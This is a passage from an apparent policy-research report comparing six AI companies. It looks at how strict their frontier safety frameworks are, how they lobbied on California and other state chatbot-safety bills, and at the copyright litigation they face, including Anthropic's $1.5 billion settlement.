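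Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on modelling how a risk could turn into harm. One of its scenarios is a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network, find sensitive data and steal it without human help, for much less than criminals charge. But under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, a model that can do this might not trigger the strongest response.

xAI came second on this measure. It sets out five steps by which AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and it counts misuse as catastrophic if it causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also calls loss of control "one of the most salient risks" in the public's mind, but sets no limit on how much of that risk it will accept. Overall, xAI identifies risks about as well as Google does, then scores 5% on treating them. This is what we would expect if Musk's alarm had influenced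 how his company described the danger but not what it agreed to do about it.

Microsoft has the opposite profile, scoring 7% on identifying risks and 28% on treating them. It is clearer about how it would protect a dangerous model than about what would make one dangerous. Its business customers are more likely to ask about security than about bioweapon scenarios, so this profile gives the signalling explanation some support. But that explanation also predicted that Microsoft would have a strict framework overall, which it does not.

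A threshold also does little to constrain a company that rarely tests for it. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to promise new tests both after a set period and after a set increase in the computing power used for training. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months, while OpenAI, Meta and xAI gave no schedule. None of the twelve stated what probability of a catastrophe it would accept, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the thresholds are set at the right level.

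### What the company must then do

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the top score of 50% for promising to stop if their safeguards are inadequate, but their promises differ widely. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reached its Critical level. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but for models already in use it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Meta promised to stop development, subject to its "uniquely enable" test.

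xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". That leaves the company to decide whether a risk is justified, and then whether to act on it. It also concerns a running system, which is presumably why METR found no condition for halting development in xAI's framework. The equal score is too generous to xAI. Microsoft got 25% for this criterion and Google 10%.

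The two strictest of the six frameworks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, already depended partly on what rivals did. Under Anthropic's framework, if another developer built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework included a similar clause. These clauses are some evidence that competitive position influenced even the companies with the strongest stated missions.

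Security measures vary more. Microsoft scored 49% for specific measures tied to its high-risk level. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%, as both described the protections for less dangerous models in detail but were vaguer about those for more dangerous ones. Google scored 25% and Meta 10%. Meta's low score is unsurprising, since it had built its reputation in AI by giving model weights away. xAI scored 0% because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

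The framework revisions that Stelling and colleagues tracked in 2025 gave xAI and Google more discretion. xAI's February draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. In the August version, xAI dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google said in version 2.0 that it would update its safety case as it learned more about threats, but under version 3.0 it may do so "if deemed necessary".

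Regulatory exposure is a plausible reason for these changes. It would be expected to make both companies word their frameworks cautiously, and xAI had become more exposed since its draft by taking over X. However, a company that wanted to move faster would have made the same edits.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies for its summer 2026 index, including all of the six except Microsoft. It gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the six areas are relevant to strictness and present harms.

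| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |

The framework grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's scores. The institute's own panel did the grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Because of this overlap, the grades add only a little support to SaferAI's finding that Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top and xAI is at the bottom, even though they show the same pattern.

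SaferAI's researchers and the institute's panel disagree about Google and Meta. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta credit for explicit threat scenarios and detailed promises to monitor models after release, and marked Google down for discretionary wording. The institute's panel was more impressed by Google's system of matching dangerous capabilities to security levels on RAND's scale. It criticised Meta for covering chemical and biological risks poorly, leaving thresholds undisclosed and giving its board no power over releases. The panel also made its assessment several months later, after both companies had updated their frameworks.

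The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Meta leads Google by less than one percentage point in SaferAI's scoring before rounding. Under SaferAI's weights, Google would probably have overtaken Meta if it had scored one step higher on two of the criteria where version 3.0 weakened its framework. We can reasonably treat the two frameworks as equally strict.

The graders' own views may also have affected the scores. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, sat on the institute's panel. Experts who worry about catastrophe may give higher marks to companies that describe the danger as they do, which would make mission belief seem to explain strictness better than it does. SaferAI's scores are less open to this objection because it takes its criteria from older industries and gives credit for ordinary features such as audits and risk officers.

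The grades for current harms cover how a company's products behave, how it responds to serious incidents, and matters such as privacy and military use. xAI failed largely because users had made Grok produce sexual images of real people, including children. The panel marked Meta down over children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding. It also considered lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT and chatbots from Character.AI, a company linked to Google, had contributed to users' deaths.

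These grades follow almost the same order as the framework grades, but that doesn't prove that companies worried about catastrophe are more careful about harm in general. Anthropic has no social network and doesn't allow teenagers to use Claude, so it has had fewer opportunities to cause the harms that lowered Meta's and xAI's grades. The grades also don't measure whether a company accepts rules on present harms, since a company could support or fight a new law whatever its safety record.

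### Promises and practice

xAI shows how far a company's conduct can depart from its framework. In July 2025, it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and test results. Its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft. When xAI published its final framework in August, those thresholds were gone.

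xAI could reply that it had published only a draft when it released Grok 4. But a company that meant to follow the draft would have had good reason to report results above its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues still gave the final version 75% for telling the public about its risks, the same score as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They were scoring what each company had written, and acknowledge that this can overrate a company that doesn't follow through.

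Google seems to do better at testing its models than at committing to safety measures. Its C+ for risk assessment in the institute's index, which grades tests that companies have carried out, matches the grades of Anthropic and OpenAI. But its framework earned only about three-fifths of their SaferAI scores. The researchers at Google DeepMind may test models thoroughly because they are worried, while the parent company avoids turning those tests into obligations. In that case, belief in the mission would explain the testing, and exposure to regulation would explain the vague promises. Google's loose framework is therefore poor evidence that its researchers aren't worried.

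Anthropic reports that it kept one demanding promise. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company activated the stronger protections its framework called ASL-3 for relevant models in May 2025 and has been improving them since. This is the company's own account, but an account of safeguards on products in use is better evidence than a promise about a future model.

The 2023 White House commitments allow a broader comparison. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored companies on them using public disclosures up to the end of 2024. xAI isn't included because it never made the commitments. The table shows the results beside SaferAI's scores.

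| Company | White House indicators met, out of 30 | White House score | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 34% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 18% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 21% |

The five companies are much closer together on this measure. Microsoft met 22 indicators and Anthropic met 24, although Microsoft's framework scored about half as much as Anthropic's. The two studies cover different promises, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that companies with loose frameworks can still keep many of their promises to governments.

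The remaining differences mostly concern dangerous capabilities and security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. They were also the only companies that had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for protecting model weights, and Meta met none.

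Small gaps in these results mean little, because a difference of one indicator could easily be a matter of judgment. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the team then settled the disagreements. Some indicators were also easy to meet. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it had worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

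### Are timing and strictness separate evidence?

SaferAI's ranking closely resembles the order in which the companies published their first frameworks. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close two rankings are. It equals 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and it is close to 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ companies without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

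where $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks. The table places Microsoft between Meta and xAI by date, although its exact date is uncertain.

| Company | Rank by date | Rank by SaferAI score | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

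The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/210$, or about 0.94. If Meta, Microsoft and xAI are treated as tied because all three published in February 2025, each gets a rank of 5 by date. The formula is only approximate when there are ties, and the exact calculation gives 0.82.

If strictness had nothing to do with timing, all 720 possible orders of the six companies would be equally likely, and a correlation this high would be luck. Only 6 of those orders would give a correlation of 0.94 or more, and 21 (2.9%) would give at least 0.83. For at least 0.77, the next possible value, the count rises to 37 (5.1%). A test that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore requires a correlation of about 0.83. The test is one-sided because it counts only correlations in which earlier publishers have stricter frameworks.

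The 0.83 requirement assumes that there are no ties, so it doesn't apply to the tied result of 0.82. When three companies share last place by date, 120 arrangements are possible, and 4 of them (3.3%) match the dates at least as well as the real scores do, so the tied result also passes. However, these calculations treat the companies as independent, which they aren't.

With only six companies, the two rankings have to match almost perfectly before we can rule out chance. A correlation of 0.7 would be convincing with fifty companies but not with six. Six is also too few to hold one explanation constant while testing another. To separate the effect of belief from that of a technical lead, for example, we would need several companies with similar leads and different beliefs.

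The high correlation also means that strictness adds little evidence beyond the publication dates. In eleven of the twelve pairs of companies whose publication dates differ, the company that published first also has the higher SaferAI score. An explanation that predicts the dates correctly will therefore get most of the strictness ranking right too, and we shouldn't count that as two successes.

Several things could explain why the companies that published early also have stricter frameworks. The same motive may have made a company both early and strict. Early publishers also had longer to improve their frameworks, and SaferAI scored the fourth version listed in the changelog of Anthropic's. But revision doesn't always make a framework stricter, as Google and xAI showed in 2025. Later publishers could have copied Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but they promised less. Having published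 mainly to keep the promise they made in Seoul, they may have seen no reason to do more than it required.

Google is the main exception to the pattern, because it published early but scored about the same as the late companies. The mission-belief explanation predicted this, and the regulatory-exposure explanation predicted that Google would word its framework cautiously. The technical-lead explanation fits less well, because Google had strong models and more money than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it could have afforded a stricter framework.

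Strictness is a better test of the regulatory exposure explanation than publication order, because the explanation predicts who would write cautiously but makes no clear prediction about who would publish first. It predicts that Anthropic would have the strictest framework, followed by Microsoft, then OpenAI and xAI, with Google and Meta last. The correlation between that order and SaferAI's is only about 0.24. OpenAI was stricter than its large consumer business would suggest, and Microsoft was looser than its moderate exposure would suggest. A low correlation among six companies can't rule the explanation out, but OpenAI was the case where belief and legal risk led to different predictions, and its score is closer to what belief predicted.

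## Chatbot safety and liability rules: what each company backed and opposed

Companies write their own safety frameworks, but legislatures and courts decide the rules on chatbots. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). A company that dislikes a bill can oppose it openly, ask for changes, leave the opposition to a trade association, or say nothing. Comparing the six companies therefore requires a scale.

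### A scale of resistance

| Step | Conduct | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support | Testimony, a letter or a public statement in the company's own name |
| 1 | Silence | No known statement or lobbying on either side |
| 2 | Seeking amendments | Testimony, a letter or a filing that asks for specific changes |
| 3 | Opposition through a trade association | An association's letter or testimony against the bill, plus separate evidence that the company shares its view |
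| 4 | Open opposition | Testimony, a letter or public criticism in the company's own name |
| 5 | Suing or funding a campaign | A court filing, or money spent on defeating the rule |

The steps run from least to most resistant, but they aren't evenly spaced. A company that supports a bill while asking for changes that would weaken it belongs at step 2. Support before a vote is better evidence than support after it, when it can no longer affect the result.

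A company's silence on a chatbot bill is the weakest evidence on the scale, because it means only that nobody has shown the company resisting the bill. In 2025, for example, Google took no public position on a California bill that would make browsers offer a setting to stop websites sharing personal data. But KPBS's *Google launched behind-the-scenes campaign against California privacy legislation; it passed anyway* (2025) reports that the company emailed small business owners asking them to sign a petition against the bill. The petition was in the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group that Google helps fund. The bill's author didn't know about the emails until a reporter asked him.

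### Two California bills

In 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship with the user. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote one of them, AB 1064, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on media and technology, sponsored it. AB 1064 began as a much broader bill on children and AI. According to an early analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have required developers to assess their products' effects before and after release, submit to independent audits and attach "nutrition labels". It would also have allowed minors who suffered actual harm to sue.

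Bauer-Kahan later cut most of this. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) sets out the final version, which applied to chatbots that remember a user's preferences, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a conversation about personal matters. It would have barred companies from offering one to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, disordered eating or crime, giving therapy without a professional's supervision, or having sexual conversations. The same test covered putting a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety, and pursuing engagement at the expense of the other safeguards.

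SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, had no such ban. It required companies to tell users they were talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for preventing content that encouraged suicide. Companies also had to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" to keep sexual material away from them. Users injured by a violation could sue for at least $1,000.

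An earlier version of SB 243 was stricter and would have stopped companies from using chatbots to boost engagement, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). Lima-Strong's *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025) reports that later amendments removed outside audits, delayed some requirements and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics then withdrew their support. The pediatricians warned that the bill might "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". Several industry groups began to back the bill as an alternative to AB 1064.

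Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. AB 1064 had passed on final votes of 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly. Newsom wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on industry pressure. Both explanations could be true, since Newsom's reason was also the industry's main argument.

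### Who fought them

Trade associations led the public opposition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) wrote to a Senate committee against AB 1064 on behalf of the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and two other groups. Lima-Strong found in state filings that TechNet and another association, the Chamber of Progress, each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying for the first half of 2025, while CCIA reported $60,000. Common Sense Media reported more than $94,000. These totals cover all the bills each group worked on and predate the final weeks of the debate. Fortune (2025) cites at least $2.5 million in lobbying by technology companies and their coalitions over the same six months, but that figure covers a series of AI bills and comes from Tech Oversight California, which campaigned for AB 1064.

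Linking this opposition to particular companies is harder. The Los Angeles Times' *AI chatbot safety bills under threat as Newsom ponders restrictions* names OpenAI, Meta and Google as members of TechNet, which opposed both bills to the end. But Google also funds the Chamber of Progress, whose chief executive called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". Google can't have agreed with both associations about SB 243, so membership alone doesn't show what a company wanted. Membership is better evidence when the company's own lobbyists or spokespeople take the same side.

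Meta is at step 4 on AB 1064 because it criticized the bill publicly in its own name. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had "concerns about the unintended consequences" of measures like it. Meta was also launching a political fund to fight state AI laws, though not this bill in particular.

OpenAI declined to comment on the bills at the time. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* later reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. That lobbying and the company's TechNet membership put it at step 3. Step 4 is arguable because its own lobbyists were involved, but the company avoided criticising the bill in public.

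Google also belongs at step 3, though the evidence is thinner. It funded or belonged to several groups that opposed AB 1064, and its campaign against the browser bill that same year shows that it used such groups to fight legislation it didn't want to oppose under its own name. The associations were therefore probably speaking for Google on AB 1064 too.

The Los Angeles Times' account has no statement from Anthropic, Microsoft or xAI. Some of them may belong to associations that opposed the bill, but there is no separate evidence that the companies themselves opposed it, so all three stay at step 1.

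### Were the objections sound?

In its letter, CCIA first objected to AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot. As of August 2025, the bill covered any system with human-like responses that was likely to meet a user's "social needs", seem human and sustain a relationship. CCIA argued that a technical support bot might qualify, because it has a name, is polite and can look up the customer's last conversation. The complaint was reasonable, and the legislature addressed it by rewriting the definition and excluding bots used only for customer service.

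The industry accepted SB 243 even though its definition is open to the same complaint. The definition also refers to human-like responses and social needs, although it has more exclusions, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). CCIA's state policy manager called SB 243 "more of a reasonable and tailored approach". Companies seem to have tolerated a vague definition when it led to disclosures and safety procedures, but not when it led to a ban.

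The objection to "not foreseeably capable" was stronger. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so no developer can rule out a harmful one, and a developer that knows this can foresee harm. Opponents gave the example of a chatbot that offers ordinary weight-loss advice to a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder. They also asked whether the rule against putting a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy would apply when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus. A court might have read the bill more sensibly, but a cautious company would probably have barred minors instead of waiting for a ruling.

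Supporters reasonably replied that a company unable to keep its chatbot from encouraging suicide shouldn't offer it to children. Some companies later accepted part of this argument. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, barred minors from their chatbots. Meta's ban covered its AI characters but not its general assistant, which suggests that companies can separate the two kinds of product more easily than CCIA claimed.

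CCIA's financial argument was much weaker. The group estimated that AB 1064 could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. To reach those figures, it assumed that a bill on children's products would effectively ban most practical uses of AI, so the state would miss most of the economic gains.

Groups that don't sell chatbots also had doubts about such bills. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warned that some liability proposals would create new problems, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought even SB 243 was too broad and would conflict with free speech. California's attorney general, however, supported AB 1064. The doubts from outside the industry suggest that the companies' objections were not just an excuse, but the objections don't explain why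 some companies pressed them harder than others.

### OpenAI's ballot proposal

After the veto, Common Sense Media planned to put stricter rules to California's voters in November 2026, and OpenAI planned a competing measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children's use of some AI systems. Under both measures, whichever received more votes would prevail. A win for OpenAI's measure would therefore have blocked the stricter one while adding little protection. A campaign for it would have belonged near the top of the scale, even though OpenAI could have presented it as support for child safety.

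OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the new measure would require companies to identify young users, give parents more control and stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence or simulating romance with children. It would also ban advertising aimed at children. This was a concession by OpenAI. A report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, said OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million. It also said the merged measure left out a clause in Common Sense Media's original proposal that would have let parents and children sue large AI companies.

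One of the main complaints was that the measure lacked a right to sue. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child-safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, which they said would limit families' ability to take companies to court. Others disliked how hard it would be to change. A critic quoted by LAist pointed out that amending it after voters approved it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI had sought the compromise because it feared a ban. That would fit Maxwell and colleagues' theory, which predicts that an industry will offer just enough to make a stricter law not worth fighting for.

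California's legislators meanwhile passed their own, stricter law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI. It requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot. By default, children can use one for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications off. The law also requires independent child-safety audits, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Legislators had removed outside audits, among other provisions, from SB 243 a year earlier.

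Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared its support for SB 1119 on the day Newsom signed it. That was too late to affect the outcome, and the statement also promoted ChatGPT for Teens, a version with built-in protections that OpenAI had already launched. A law that makes rivals build similar protections is less of a burden for a company that already has them. Even so, it is odd for a company that earns its money from consumers to welcome daily time limits, and OpenAI had moved a long way from its 2025 position.

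### Google and the 2026 state bills

Google supported some chatbot bills much earlier in the process. In *Six states, one playbook*, the AI policy publication Transformer compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed but added protections for companies. Five exempted chatbots that are part of another service. The bills also limited who could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Several applied their rules on children only when a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor.

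Google backed the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role in writing them. An executive at the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on individual provisions. The similar wording suggests that the bills had a common source but doesn't prove that Google drafted them, though it could have shaped them without writing the first versions.

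Hawaii's public record shows what Google asked for. Its testimony on SB 3001 is in a collection that opens with Tolentino (2026), in *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*. Google called the bill "thoughtful and effective" and said that good legislation could set a minimum standard for the whole industry. It then asked legislators to:

- delete a provision that it said would let individuals sue;
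- exclude people who use a chatbot without an account;
- exclude AI features inside other products, such as Google Maps and Google Docs;
- require reminders every three hours instead of every hour;
- give companies a year to prepare.

Some of these requests are sensible, since few people become emotionally attached to a summary in Google Docs and California's law already used the three-hour interval. Excluding guests is harder to defend, because a teenager could avoid the protections by not logging in. Google's support therefore belongs at step 2.

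A later version, Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD2* (2026), went beyond deleting the provision on private lawsuits by stating that the law created no private right to sue and could not support a lawsuit under any other law. It also protected developers from liability when another company used their model in a chatbot that broke the rules. Google had not asked for that protection in its testimony. Aidgentic, a small company that builds on such models, had asked for nearly the opposite because it thought only developers could fix a model's flaws.

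The Hawaii bill also shows that Google evidently accepted vague wording where it thought it already complied and private lawsuits were ruled out. The state's attorney general warned that terms such as "simulate emotional dependence" were undefined and might violate the First Amendment, and recommended deleting that part of the bill. Google praised the restrictions on romantic or sentient personas for minors, which it had already designed Gemini to avoid.

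Google's trade associations were less enthusiastic about the Hawaii bill. The Chamber of Progress warned that it might force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. NetChoice, to which Google also belongs, testified against the bill in March, objecting most to its limits on targeted advertising (Bos, 2026, *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*). A footnote said that NetChoice's views were not necessarily those of its members. The testimony doesn't show whether Google sincerely disagreed with its associations or was glad to let them attack the parts that threatened its advertising.

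Colorado legislators considered a narrower exemption in a similar bill, which became law on 29 May (BillTrack50, 2026). An amendment in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* would have exempted AI features inside other software, unless they encouraged emotional dependence or belonged to a social media platform. Google Docs would probably have been exempt, but Meta's chatbots on Instagram would not. Google and Meta therefore have less similar interests in such bills than their shared trade associations suggest. Child-safety groups still opposed the Colorado bill. According to the Miami Herald, one bereaved mother objected because it required new protections only where "technically feasible".

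### Lawsuits and federal bills

Companies had good reason to care about who could sue them. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC. In the Raine case, OpenAI's main defence was that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

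Families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Google argued that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or run the chatbot, but both settled in January 2026. Google could not use that defence when a family sued over Gemini, its own chatbot. It responded that its chatbots are designed not to encourage self-harm and "generally perform well" in such conversations, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026).

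Meta's largest cases concerned social media. Axios reported that when New Mexico demanded chatbot records for a child-safety case it had brought in 2023, Meta argued that chatbots were irrelevant to the case and that it couldn't produce the records in time. In August 2026, Meta settled with California and 28 other states, which had accused it of designing features to addict children. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot* (2026) puts the settlement at up to $18 billion, while Biometric Update puts it at $1.8 billion. Either sum gives Meta a strong reason to fear similar claims about its chatbots.

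Microsoft's Copilot has drawn less litigation than ChatGPT. In December 2025, the heirs of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued Microsoft and OpenAI, but over ChatGPT rather than Copilot. They alleged that ChatGPT had fed the son's delusions and that Microsoft had approved the release of the model behind it. The best-known claims against xAI concern sexual images, not conversations with teenagers.

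The free speech defence remains unsettled. CCIA relied on a 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech, and let the case continue. If other judges take that approach, existing product liability law could do some of what AB 1064 was meant to do.

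The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so people harmed by a defective one could sue its developer. Hawley had described both ideas to Chalfant (2025) in *Uncommon bonds*, calling the right to sue a longer-term solution.

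These bills reveal less about the companies than the state bills do, because a company has little need to take a position on a bill that isn't close to passing. Chalfant reported that OpenAI added safety features for teenagers in September 2025, possibly to ward off federal regulation. After lawmakers complained about an internal Meta document that had allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with children, Meta defended its existing policies and said the problem came from erroneous notes that it had since removed.

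Amodei, by contrast, called for basic federal guardrails and transparency rules. He told reporters that it was "truly irresponsible" for companies to oppose them while people were alleging that chatbots had enabled suicides. He said this while Newsom was considering AB 1064 and SB 243, so Anthropic would have given up little by endorsing either bill. It instead took its strongest public positions on transparency and outside oversight of AI developers.

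### What the companies had at stake

The table compares the companies' positions with the exposure to present-harm rules that their audiences and legal histories gave them.

| Company | Exposure to present-harm rules | AB 1064 in 2025 | Chatbot rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Very high | Step 4: public criticism | No clear position |
| Google | Very high | Step 3: through associations, on indirect evidence | Step 2: supported state bills and sought amendments |
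| OpenAI | High | Step 3: through lobbyists and an association | Step 0: backed a compromise measure and SB 1119 |
| xAI | High | Step 1: silence | Step 1: silence |
| Microsoft | Moderate | Step 1: silence | Step 1: silence |
| Anthropic | Low, except on copyright | Step 1: silence | Step 1: silence on teenagers' chatbots |

Regulatory exposure fits the companies' responses to AB 1064 well. Nine pairs of companies differ in both exposure and resistance, and in all nine the more exposed company resisted more. This result depends on treating three companies' silence as a lack of resistance, and on placing Google at step 3 mostly because of the associations it paid. If Google is moved down to silence, three of the nine pairs drop out and OpenAI appears more resistant than Google, even though Google is more exposed.

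Competitive position predicts nearly the same pattern, except for Google, because limiting teenagers' chatbots would do little damage to its advertising income. But Google would still worry about lawsuits, and it asked Hawaii to remove the right to sue, among other things. Regulatory exposure therefore explains the pattern slightly better than competitive position does.

The idea that companies worried about catastrophe also worry more about harm in general fits the evidence poorly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had shown more concern about catastrophe than Microsoft or xAI, yet OpenAI and Google resisted AB 1064 more than those two companies did. The other version of mission belief, in which companies focus on catastrophe at the expense of other harms, is still consistent with the evidence because it doesn't imply that believers would be more accommodating of chatbot rules.

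Anthropic's restraint is the best evidence on this subject that safety beliefs shaped a company's position, but Microsoft was about as restrained. Microsoft showed little sign of a safety mission and, like Anthropic, had less at stake than OpenAI or Meta. Lower stakes could therefore explain Anthropic's silence without its beliefs.

Anthropic's ban on Claude users under 18 may reflect caution. The company gave up teenage customers whom OpenAI and Google accepted, although a company that sells mainly to businesses loses little by doing so. The ban also limits what Anthropic would have to do under SB 1119, because most of that law applies only to chatbots that children may use. Anthropic would still have to either determine its users' ages by approved methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. It would also have to publish a general description of how it checks ages.

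In the week Newsom signed SB 1119, he also signed laws to improve oversight of AI companies, including one on independent organisations that evaluate them. Education Week reported that Anthropic supported those laws. Anthropic was therefore willing to campaign publicly for California laws, but on the subject its founders cared about most. Endorsing the AI LEAD Act would be better evidence of a general concern about harm, because a ban on teenage users would not protect Anthropic from lawsuits by adults.

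Regulatory exposure seems to explain OpenAI's change of position better than a change of belief does. The company opposed AB 1064, then accepted tougher rules as lawsuits accumulated and Common Sense Media threatened to put a ban on the ballot. The deaths may also have shaken its leaders. But the compromise they backed reportedly dropped the right to sue, which a company worried about its legal exposure would most want to remove.

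xAI's silence is the hardest to explain. It had introduced flirtatious animated companions in July 2025, two months before the legislature passed AB 1064, so both exposure and competitive position predict that it would fight the bill. One possibility is that it didn't need to. When trade associations defeat a bill, every developer benefits, including those that spent nothing and said nothing.

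## Copyright, discrimination and deepfake rules, preemption and campaign money

xAI kept quiet about chatbot bills, but it took both California and Colorado to court over other AI laws. If regulatory exposure explains how companies treat present-harm rules, each company should fight hardest on the subjects where it has most to lose. Copyright is the best test for Anthropic, which has little to lose from the other rules.

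### Copyright and the Anthropic settlement

In American courts, developers argue that training on copyrighted text without permission is fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying, especially when the copy serves a new purpose. Anthropic made that argument to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, a month after it published its framework, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made similar arguments. Musk went further in 2025, when he agreed with a call to "delete all IP law".

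A group of authors sued Anthropic in 2024, alleging that it had used pirated copies of their books to train Claude. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use. But he also ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. He found that Anthropic had acted lawfully when it bought printed books in bulk and scanned them.

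When Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of others whose books were in the library, Anthropic first asked an appeals court to step in, arguing that the possible damages were large enough to force a settlement however strong its defence was. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion that September, three months before a trial on damages.

The settlement covers more than 480,000 titles at $3,000 to $3,100 each, and Anthropic must destroy its pirated files, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. For 480,000 titles, that comes to between $360 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The Indian Express mentions potential damages of hundreds of billions, which would require counting many more of the pirated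 books.

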